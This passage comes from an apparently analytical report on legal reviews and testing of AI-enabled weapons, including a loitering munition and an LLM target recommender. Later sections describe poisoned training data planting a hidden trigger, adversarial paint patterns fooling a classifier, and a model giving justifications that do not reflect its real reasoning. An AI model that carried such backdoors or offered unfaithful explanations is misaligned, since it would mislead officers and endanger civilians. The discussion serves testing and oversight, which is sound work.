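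System B, the language model that recommends targets, has no warhead, so the health and environment headings do not apply to it. Its "targeting mechanism" is the model and the officer who reads its recommendations. For both systems, a technical description does not establish what the model learned.

### From the rules to the facts

To apply the ban on indiscriminate weapons, the reviewer needs to know whether users can direct the system at a military objective and contain its effects. The reviewer needs more detail to apply the principle of distinction. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that this duty concerns the particular object under attack, not the category it belongs to. Even if mobile rocket launchers are always lawful targets, someone still has to establish that the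 object in front of the sensor is a launcher. The ICRC's draft rules of the 1950s already contained both conditions.

The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and singling out the actual person or object for attack. He concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify when activating an autonomous weapon, because there is not yet a particular target to verify. The officer who launches System A can confirm that armoured vehicles are lawful targets and that intelligence places some in the area. The classifier does the remaining verification in flight, once there is a particular vehicle to assess. If Sari is right, a reviewer needs to know how well the classifier identifies individual vehicles in the conditions where it will be used, and an average over a large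 trial is only indirect evidence of that.

The rules on proportionality and precautions depend on a commander's ability to foresee a weapon's effects. A commander must have some idea of what the weapon might hit before weighing the expected harm to civilians, and must know what makes it dangerous before choosing a safer hour or a safer weapon. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security said on 2 September 2026 that these rules presume that attackers can foresee the effects of an attack, even though no treaty on humanitarian law lists predictability as a separate requirement.

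A reviewer therefore needs to know how System A's munition performs, including how often the classifier confuses a lorry with a tank. The reviewer also needs to know whether the people who launch it can recognise beforehand the situations in which such confusion becomes likely. Even perfect error statistics would not help those people if they never saw the statistics.

### Normal or expected use

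Reviewers assess all of this for the weapon's normal or expected use. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, that means normal use as the state anticipates it at the time of the review. The Protocol's negotiators had also recorded that a state need not analyse every possible misuse, since soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully.

This limit works well for a rifle, which performs much the same in every country. But a classifier's performance depends on its surroundings, so a vague statement of expected use leaves the reviewer unsure what to assess. "Use against armoured vehicles" could mean use in a snowy forest in January or on a motorway crowded with refugees' cars in August. A usable statement for System A would give the terrain, season, light, altitude, and the civilian and military vehicles likely to be present. It would also cover camouflage and decoys, because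 armies routinely hide and imitate vehicles, which makes enemy deception a normal condition of use rather than misuse.

One way to write such a statement is to start from worked scenarios. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has compiled a set that places autonomous weapons in realistic operations, with legal questions for each. It ran four workshops on them for delegates during the last Geneva session, according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

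For System B, expected use includes the officers' habits. If a headquarters generates two hundred recommendations a day and gives officers three minutes for each, a three-minute check is the normal use, even if the manual advises careful scrutiny. An officer who approves an entry without opening the evidence may be disobeying instructions, but if the workload makes this likely, a reviewer who dismisses it as misuse is not assessing the system as it will be used.

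### Reliability, predictability and explainability

A system can have one of these three properties and lack another, although people often use the words together and delegates in Geneva sometimes used them almost interchangeably.

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its function under stated conditions. If System A correctly identifies 97 of 100 vehicles over open desert in daylight, its reliability under those conditions is 97 per cent. The figure means little unless the conditions are reported with it.

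Predictability is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do in given circumstances and what effects it will have. If the classifier misses every tank under a camouflage net, it is unreliable against those tanks but still predictable, so a commander can plan to use another system against them.

The reverse case is worse for a reviewer: a system that is reliable on average but unpredictable in the single case. The average error rate in a trial is

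$$\bar{e} = \sum_{c} p(c)\,e(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of the trial that took place in condition $c$, and $e(c)$ is the error rate in that condition. Imagine 1,000 passes over vehicles. In 900 of them, over open country, the classifier makes 9 errors. In the other 100, on roads beside villages, it makes 21. The average error rate is 3 per cent, but the two rates behind it are 1 per cent and 21 per cent. A commander who has the breakdown can keep the munition away from villages. Now suppose the classifier's errors depend on some pattern of shadow that nobody thought to record. The average is still 3 per cent, and it will stay there as long as the mix of shadows does, but nobody can say whether tonight's launch is one of the dangerous ones.

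Artillery shells stray too, but gunners know how widely they scatter around the aim point and can keep that distance from a hospital. With System A, the only firm limit on where the munition might strike by mistake is the edge of the area that the officer drew before launch, so it may dive on a school bus four kilometres from the nearest tank.

Explainability is how far engineers can give people a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. Suppose System A dives on a timber lorry during a trial, and engineers establish that its classifier mistook the projecting logs for a gun barrel. They can then expect similar errors with pipe carriers and mobile cranes, which the trial did not include. Here the explanation helps engineers predict failures, but prediction and explanation are each possible without the other. A gunner can predict a shell's range from a table of trial shots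 without knowing any aerodynamics, and an investigator can fully explain a failure that no one predicted.

The word "true" in that definition matters most for System B. The system gives a fluent justification with every recommendation, but the justification may cite a patrol report that had no influence on the model's choice. An officer who finds the justification convincing may still not know why the model made the recommendation.

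Of the three properties, predictability has the strongest legal basis, because the rules on proportionality and precautions make little sense without it. Reliability contributes to predictability. Explainability seems to matter more as a means to other ends, because it helps people foresee behaviour in untested conditions and helps investigators after something has gone wrong. Goussac and Liivoja treat it as nearly indispensable. That may be right in practice for many learned models. If so, the reason is that their behaviour is hard to foresee in other ways, not that any rule requires explanations as such.

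### How much error the law tolerates

Treaties sometimes set maximum failure rates for weapons. The 1996 protocol on mines allows at most 10 per cent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand to still work as mines after 120 days. No treaty sets a similar limit on how often a weapon may select the wrong target.

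Such a figure would be hard to write, because the same classifier can cause very different harm in different places. Suppose System A detects a fraction $d$ of the armoured vehicles it passes and mistakes a fraction $f$ of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. If the area holds $T$ armoured and $C$ civilian vehicles, and the munition meets them in random order, the chance that it dives on a civilian vehicle is roughly

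$$\frac{fC}{fC + dT}$$

Suppose the classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of armoured vehicles ($d = 0.9$) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones ($f = 0.01$). With ten armoured vehicles and twenty civilian ones in the area, the chance that the weapon dives on a civilian vehicle is about 2 per cent. With ten armoured vehicles and a thousand civilian ones, it is about 53 per cent. A treaty that limited only $f$ would permit both launches or neither, despite this difference in risk.

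Without a number, a reviewer can compare the system with the weapons and soldiers it would replace. If System A makes fewer mistakes than a crew with binoculars, refusing to field it could lead to more civilian deaths. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a related claim that Russia's delegate made at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. He said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the harmful effects that humanitarian law is concerned with.

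Comparing System A's error rate with that of soldiers is difficult because armies seldom know how often their soldiers misidentify targets, since mistakes often go unreported. The errors also differ in kind. A tired crew may mistake a lorry for a tank in fog but will usually understand a white flag, whereas a classifier trained on vehicle shapes may perform better in fog but fail to detect the flag. Every copy of System A also has the same weakness, so an unusual type of civilian vehicle could be attacked along a whole front, whereas one crew's bad judgement affects only that crew's attacks.

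Doing better than a careless baseline also does not satisfy the law, because each attack must comply with it. Comparison is relevant to the rule on precautions, since a commander choosing between available weapons must take feasible steps to minimise civilian harm. But a comparison can show that System A is the better of two choices without showing that either is lawful.

Another approach makes the standard depend on the context of use. Several states in Geneva wanted a system to be "sufficiently" or "adequately" predictable, meaning predictable enough for the people in charge to make the judgements the law requires of them. This fits humanitarian law generally, in which commanders apply terms such as "feasible" and "excessive" without numerical thresholds. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation pointed out that the legal standard is prospective "and not of perfect prediction".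 This is a fair reply to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument that the law requires full prediction.

The reviewer works before the context of use exists, and an adverb does not help in deciding whether 97 per cent is enough. The reviewer therefore has to set conditions of use, which can be worked out from the formula above. If a ministry would accept one wrong dive in twenty, and there are ten armoured vehicles in the area, it should bar System A from any area with more than about 47 civilian vehicles. The law does not set the one-in-twenty limit, so somebody in the ministry has to choose it and be ready to defend it. The calculation also assumes that $f$ is still 0.01 where crews will launch.

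A third approach sets a minimum based on what users can know and control. The December 2025 draft from Geneva, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the degree that humanitarian law requires in the situation. Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires, and the ICRC's 2006 guide lists control over effects in time and space among the facts to collect. The draft adds the requirement that users be able to anticipate the effects. The ICRC had gone further in 2021, when it recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it described as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

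The outcome of a review depends on how precisely an officer must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. An officer launching System A can anticipate that it will strike something resembling an armoured vehicle, inside a marked area, within the next forty minutes. Nearly every system would pass if that were enough, but hardly any autonomous weapon would if the officer had to foresee which vehicle it will strike. The most workable reading is between these two, and allows limits on a weapon's use to make up for what the officer cannot foresee, as they do for artillery. An officer who cannot say which vehicle System A will strike may still know that every vehicle in a small stretch of desert belongs to the enemy, whereas the same uncertainty would rule out a launch on a busy road.

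The three approaches conflict less than the debate suggests. A ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit rules out some systems or uses entirely. For the rest, the context determines how much error is tolerable, and comparison with other weapons is useful evidence of whether a commander could feasibly have done better. The law sets no accuracy rate that every weapon must meet, so a vendor's claim of "99 per cent accuracy" cannot by itself show that a weapon is lawful.

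### What governments agreed in Geneva

The group of experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty to which the mines protocol belongs. The group worked by consensus, so any state could block a text. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had a mandate to produce "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group held thirty days of formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026.

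The draft of 18 December 2025 already contained much of what a reviewer would want. Besides the bar on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, it called for legal reviews and for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also said that states should use testing, realistic simulations and training to ensure that people understand a system's capabilities and limitations "in their expected use", and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The draft did not use the words predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers at an online consultation in January pointed out that predictability, reliability and traceability were missing. The draft also presented reviews and testing as things states should do "in addition to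 their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for that phrase to be deleted because it wanted the text to become binding law.

Before the group reconvened on 31 August 2026, the chair added a subparagraph with the missing words. Delegations understood it very differently, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for human control and accountability. Ukraine, the only speaker that day with a large drone war on its own territory, wanted to keep predictability and reliability and called the wording "ordinary common sense", arguing that any responsible user or commander would care about both.

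Australia saw a difficulty in using terms that each have a separate technical meaning. Its delegate said a system needed to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law, so Australia supported a qualifier such as "adequately". Singapore agreed, noting that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. Japan supported a similar French proposal. Such a qualifier would have made clear that the text did not require perfection, though it would not have specified the standard.

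The United Kingdom proposed adding "sufficiently" before "predictable" and "anticipated" before "effects". Its delegate said that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. He or she added that engineers use "traceable" to mean that a system's history, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, rather than that a decision can be traced to an accountable person. Britain thought the text would be clearer if it referred simply to explainability. That would have been tidier, but it would have dropped the separate idea of traceability. A log can show investigators which version of System A flew and what its camera saw even when no engineer can explain why it dived.

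The Utrecht speaker proposed a fallback in case the subparagraph was dropped. The rest of the draft already covered predictability in its bar on effects that users cannot anticipate, reliability in its passages on testing and biased data, and explainability in its requirement that people understand the system. Only traceability was not properly covered, so the speaker suggested adding a sentence requiring states to keep operational logs.

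Delegates also disagreed about tests. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted simulations to be "realistic", while Britain wanted to require simulations only when necessary. The ICRC, which had published a working paper (2026) with elements for a binding treaty a few days before the session, proposed a reference to representativeness. Mexico accepted this, and Singapore and Panama backed the ICRC's wording. "Representative" is arguably the more useful word for a reviewer, because a realistic simulation can still depict a different country from the one where the weapon will be used.

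The chair kept the disputed terms in the revised draft of 3 September because they were very important to many delegations, and he added an explanation of what they meant in this setting. He also made a smaller change to the same paragraph, which now provided that a system's use and effects "can be understood". According to that day's United Nations transcript, he told the group he had made this change because understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording weakens the standard, because it could be met if a specialist could understand the system's effects after a month of study, even if the officer who launches it understands very little.

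On the last day of the talks, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the document behind closed doors and removed the language requiring weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The document also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and its scope narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law. The report is dated 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations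 had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. After its adoption, the chair said its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. The agreed text therefore keeps a version of the idea behind predictability and explainability, but not the words. Their omission changes little for a reviewer in law, because the rules on proportionality and precautions require foresight regardless of what a diplomatic text says. It may matter more in practice, because a ministry lawyer who wants a manufacturer to hand over logs or explain a result cannot cite this report for those terms, although,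 as the British delegate had noted, they appear in other multilateral and national statements on responsible use.

The report also describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technical parts, "operating together", that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening. System A fits this description. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair stated for the record that a system still fits if people set only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack.

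System B alone does not fit, because an officer decides on every target. That could change if an army connected it to a network that includes autonomous munitions. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which tied them closely to a weapon. The final wording is looser and may cover sensors and software merely because they can contribute to an attack, so states might have to review them under Article 36. He adds that it is unclear whether anyone intended this.

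The text creates no new duties. Before the adoption, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that in its understanding "must" in the report reflects only a state's existing obligations, and each state will conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. Two days earlier, Ukraine had instead described weapons review as an emerging standard of international law that the text might help to develop.

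*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the treaty's Review Conference decided in November 2026 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with its legal status left open, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

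### Five questions

States reviewing a weapon before 2028 will therefore have to rely on the existing rules. Five questions summarize what those rules require a reviewer to know about an AI-enabled system. No treaty contains these questions, and good answers to all five would not make a banned weapon lawful.

1. What does the system do, and on what cues? Distinction depends on whether System A responds to features that make a vehicle a military objective or to something that merely accompanied tanks in the training pictures.
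2. How often does it err, and how? A missed tank and a burning ambulance may both count as one error in a trial, but only the second is a civilian loss.
3. Where does that stop holding? Error rates belong to the conditions in which somebody measured them, and a reviewer can write sensible restrictions only with some idea of where they change.
4. Can users anticipate and limit its effects? For System A this concerns what the officer knows about the area at launch and what the limits on time and place leave exposed. For System B it concerns whether officers can spot a bad recommendation in the minutes they have.
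5. Is the system in use the one that was reviewed? Two shells from the same production line are alike for legal purposes, but a software update can change what System A treats as a tank without altering anything a soldier could see.

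## What testing can show about a weapon with a narrow task

In behavioural evaluation, engineers give a model inputs and measure what it does. Running many such trials and counting the errors is the most direct way to learn how often a system errs. The method suits System A, the loitering munition, because its task is narrow. On a test range, engineers know what every vehicle is, and on each pass over a vehicle the munition either dives or does not.

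A test programme for System A might begin by running the classifier on stored images that its developers have not seen. Engineers would then run the munition's complete software in a simulator, and finally fly munitions without warheads over a range where they have parked tanks, lorries, tractors and an armoured ambulance. Passes over the tanks show whether the weapon works well enough to buy, but a legal reviewer learns more from passes over vehicles that the munition must not attack, where any dive counts as a failure.

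### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the munition makes 300 passes over such vehicles and never dives. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since a rare fault may not have had time to occur. To work out how high the rate could be, let $p$ be the chance of failure on each pass, and assume that the passes are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of $n$ passes without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as $p$ rises, so a long clean run makes high failure rates implausible. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate left, $p_u$, satisfies

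$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact bound for small medical studies, where doctors who see no side effects in a few patients may wrongly conclude that a treatment is harmless. Drug regulators use the approximate version, the "rule of 3", as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For System A, assuming a range that manages 80 passes a day, the bound gives these figures:

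| Clean passes | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence | Days of flying |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | under 10% | less than 1 |
| 300 | under 1% | 4 |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% | 38 |
| 30,000 | under 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 375 |

The "95 per cent" describes the method. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, a run of 300 passes would produce no failures only about one time in twenty. This matters if developers retrain the classifier after every failure and start counting again. A team that tried twenty versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, should expect about one of them to complete the run without a failure. A reviewer therefore needs to know about the abandoned runs as well as the successful one. A single failure in 300 passes raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

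The bound also applies to each condition separately. If only 30 of the 300 passes took place at dusk, the absence of failures supports a failure rate of under 10 per cent at dusk, even though the bound for all 300 passes is lower.

### When most vehicles are civilian

Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is low enough depends on how many civilian vehicles the munition passes. Suppose that 1 vehicle in 200 in an area is a lawful target, and that System A flags 95 per cent of targets and 1 per cent of other vehicles. Among 20,000 vehicles, it would flag 95 of the 100 targets and 199 of the 19,900 other vehicles. Only about 32 per cent of the 294 flagged vehicles would be targets. Engineers call this share precision and often include it in test reports. On a test range with equal numbers of tanks and lorries, System A would score 99 per cent, so a reviewer who reads "99 per cent precision" should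 ask what mix of vehicles produced it.

Better detection would hardly help. If the classifier found all 100 targets, the share of its target identifications that were correct would rise only to 33 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 4,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 12,000 passes over civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

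In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft from the ground, faced a far more lopsided mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles. Patriot's computer classified objects in flight by criteria that engineers had programmed, not with a model trained on examples, but the same arithmetic applies. In thirty days of fighting, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But American crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified one, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

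These two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the eleven engagements by American units, according to the Army study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). But the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which implies about one fatal error per million observations, or fewer. Showing such a rate through error-free trials alone would take about three million trials.

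Hawley found that a series of operational tests had nevertheless exposed misclassification by Patriot's automated logic. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and information about it was not added to crews' training or procedures. Training exercises had also shown that the electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed poorly. So a fairly small number of tests can reveal a fault, even when it would be too expensive to run enough tests to show that the fault is acceptably rare.

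### When the battlefield differs from the range

Both calculations assume that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it.

In the mildest case, only the mix of conditions changes. The classifier in the earlier example had an error rate of 1 per cent over open country and 21 per cent near villages, which averaged 3 per cent in its trial. If a unit made six in ten of its passes near villages, the average would be 13 per cent. A reviewer who has the separate figures can calculate this before anyone launches a munition.

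Testers cannot measure how a system performs in conditions that were missing from the trial. The US Air Force discovered this with an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Engineers then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although it estimated that it was right 90 per cent of the time. Defense One reported his remarks in December 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not establish which change reduced the program's accuracy.

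The misplaced confidence is especially troubling for a weapon like System A, which dives when a score passes a threshold. It could also defeat a safeguard in American policy. Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended should stop or seek human input (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Nobody supervises System A after launch, so it could only break off the attack, and nothing would trigger that if its classifier were very confident when wrong. Testers should therefore check whether the scores are accurate, for example by finding out whether nine in ten of the vehicles that score 0.9 are armoured vehicles, and should repeat the check in unfamiliar conditions.

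Image recognition has improved since 2021, but recent evidence from the field is still mixed. In March 2026, Air Force Times quoted Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. This is one manufacturer's estimate of missed targets, which waste munitions but do not in themselves harm civilians. The article also repeated Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, for the Maven targeting software. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects overall and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent overall for human analysts. Drones cannot yet consistently carry out missions on complex battlefields without human control, according to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*.

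Reports of successful demonstrations add little to this evidence. A Swedish drone chose and struck a target in a NATO-backed trial (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). For this single trial ($n = 1$), the formula above shows only that the failure rate is probably below 95 per cent.

Testers can better address distribution shift by basing test conditions on the weapon's expected use. They could start from the UNIDIR scenarios in Lopez Conte's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) and add the terrain, traffic and camouflage of the region where the army expects to fight.

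### Shared errors and models that only look alike

The failure-rate bound also depends on the passes being independent. Testers who fly 30 passes over each of ten lorries without a failure can claim a failure rate of under 1 per cent if all 300 results are independent. If the classifier's output depends only on the lorry, they have effectively run ten trials and can claim only a rate of under 26 per cent. The correct bound will usually be between these figures, because light and angle also vary from pass to pass. Testing more kinds of lorry would improve the evidence more than flying more passes over the same ones.

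A similar problem arises in use, because every copy of System A runs the same model. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions in one day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a wrong dive. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about one wrong dive, and ten would be extraordinary. If the errors instead come from a type of haze that occurs on one day in a hundred and affects every copy, the average is still one wrong dive per hundred launches, but on a hazy day all 100 munitions dive wrongly. A test report could show the same failure rate in both cases. A reviewer can reduce the danger by requiring units to launch a few munitions first and examine the results before launching the rest.

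Models with equal test scores may also behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers with the same design, training images and settings. They changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines, among other things, the values a model starts with. The 50 models scored nearly the same on ordinary test images, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then degraded the images. On heavily pixelated ones, average accuracy fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary images gave little indication of how well it would do on the degraded ones.

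The researchers call the cause underspecification, meaning that the training task does not determine which of many equally good models the training program will produce. One version of System A's classifier might rely mostly on turrets and another on tracks. Both versions would pass on a range where every tank's turret and tracks are visible, but they would fail in different cases once mud or netting covered one of these features. The effect persisted in larger models. Among 30 models that other developers had first trained on a much bigger set of images, the standard deviation was 0.09 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

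A medical experiment in the same study more closely resembles a change of equipment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point. The models' results varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also checked how closely two of the models' stated confidence matched their actual results. The two models were almost identical in this respect on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. An army that fitted System A with a new camera could not assume that the old results still applied.

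Test results apply directly only to the trained model that was tested. If the manufacturer runs the same training program again on the same data, it gets a different model, and the earlier results are only indirect evidence about it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to account for this possibility and for the effects of compressing a model to fit different hardware. Compression is relevant to System A because a munition that flies without a radio link needs a model small enough to run on board.

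Testers can use underspecification to choose what to test next. If developers train several versions of a classifier, the images on which the versions disagree show where the training data did not determine the answer. In the study by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of the 50 classifiers disagreed on 51 per cent of images of objects in unusual settings and positions, but on only about 25 per cent of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

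Testers can also run stress tests to look for the cues a model relies on. They might break down error rates by terrain, add artificial snow to every image, or change one detail at a time. If the score for a tank drops sharply when engineers digitally remove the churned mud around it, the classifier was relying on the mud. Such tests give a reviewer some evidence about what the system responds to, but only for the details that testers thought to change.

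### Simulators need tests of their own

Flight tests alone cannot cover everything System A might meet. Weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action could easily combine into billions or trillions of different conditions, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). A simulator can run 30,000 passes overnight, including passes over crowded roads that would be too dangerous to fly. But it measures the classifier's response to artificial images, and real images may contain glare, dust or worn paint that the simulator's designers left out.

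Engineers can validate a simulator by flying some real passes, recreating each one in software and comparing the results. If all 200 comparisons agree, that is good evidence that the simulator captures common effects in those conditions. But a simulator that omits the cause of a fault occurring once in 10,000 real passes would almost certainly match all 200 as well. The 30,000 simulated passes would then show no failures because the fault could not occur in them. To support a claim about very rare failures with simulated trials, engineers need some other reason to believe that the simulator includes their causes.

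The problem is worse if developers also trained the classifier on artificial images, as they increasingly do when real pictures of enemy equipment are scarce. If the same software generates both the training and test images, anything missing from the training images is also missing from the test images, so the classifier will look better than it is.

The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to validate simulations, and particularly to check how faithfully the simulations represent the system's performance and environment. Test plans must also distinguish real data from artificial data. The manual includes simulation as a way to examine rare and dangerous conditions. This is sensible, but engineers have the fewest real results from those conditions to compare with the simulations.

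People are even harder to simulate, and System A's safety depends partly on the officer who chooses the area. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody can yet model teams of people and machines in a validated way, and that testers of most systems can hope for tens of participants at best. If 20 officers each choose a suitable area in an exercise, the upper bound on the rate of unsuitable choices is still about 14 per cent. A reviewer can compensate by requiring a second officer to check the area, or by making the choice simpler.

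### An enemy chooses the inputs

Random trials measure how often a weapon fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, but enemies do try. Suppose that one paint pattern in 10,000 makes System A mistake a lorry for a tank. If testers paint each of 300 lorries with a random pattern, they have about a 3 per cent chance of including the harmful one. An enemy who discovers that pattern can paint it on a hundred cheap lorries so that munitions are wasted on them. The failure rate in the test report would be accurate for random patterns, but the officer launching the weapon could not use it to predict how often the weapon would fail against that enemy.

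An enemy may be able to deceive the software without knowing how it works. Drones built to resemble birds evaded detection at a US Air Force exercise (Nieberg, 2026, *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection*). Soldiers used camouflage and decoys long before armies used learned models, but a classifier may also fail on small or odd-looking changes that would not deceive a person.

An enemy could also tamper with the model before the army receives it. Goussac and Liivoja point out in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a model trained on manipulated data may misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions do not reveal. For instance, the model might identify vehicles correctly unless a certain symbol appears on the roof. Testers who do not know the symbol have almost no chance of finding it by flying more passes.

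The Department of Defense's manual requires hostile testing as part of live-fire evaluation, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Testers must try to deceive the model with altered inputs and corrupt its data. They must also question the model and try to extract information from it. If an attack succeeds, the reviewer knows the weapon has that weakness, and the ministry must fix it or restrict the weapon's use. A failed attack is harder to interpret. The failure-rate formula does not apply because the testers chose their attacks deliberately, and a more skilful opponent might have succeeded. The reviewer should ask how long the testers spent, how much they knew about the model and what they tried.

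### What American test guidance requires

Manual 5000.101 took effect in December 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon issued two guidebooks for the earlier testing done during a system's development. The first, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in input and depend on their training data in complicated ways. It adds that these factors and frequent changes to the systems make it hard to generalise from particular tests. Reviewers can cite this admission, which comes from an organisation that buys such systems, when a manufacturer presents one good trial as conclusive.

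The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, published seven months later, recommends combining several kinds of evidence because no single method is sufficient. Engineers begin with individual AI components and small experiments, then test larger assemblies and finally the complete weapon, using simulation, mathematical analysis and live trials. They combine the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to the evidence for it. A legal reviewer can then trace a claim such as "System A does not attack lorries in daylight" to the trials behind it and ask which lorries the testers used.

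The manual's most useful rule is that testers must keep an independent set of examples that the developers never see. The set must exclude examples from the training set and the developers' own tests, and it must include conditions that differ from those in training. If developers could see the set, they might adjust the model, even unintentionally, until it did well on those particular examples. The manual also suggests that testers expand the set over time. Under another provision, testers evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for. For System A, they could show officers a map and a weather forecast, ask where the munition is likely to make mistakes, and compare the answers with the trial results.

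The manual calls for programmes to report accuracy, precision and other measures, adapted to the mission, but it sets no limit on wrong dives. It covers System A better than System B. It excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures mature. The autonomy guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action. General-purpose models need different evaluation methods.

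### Limits on area, time and target

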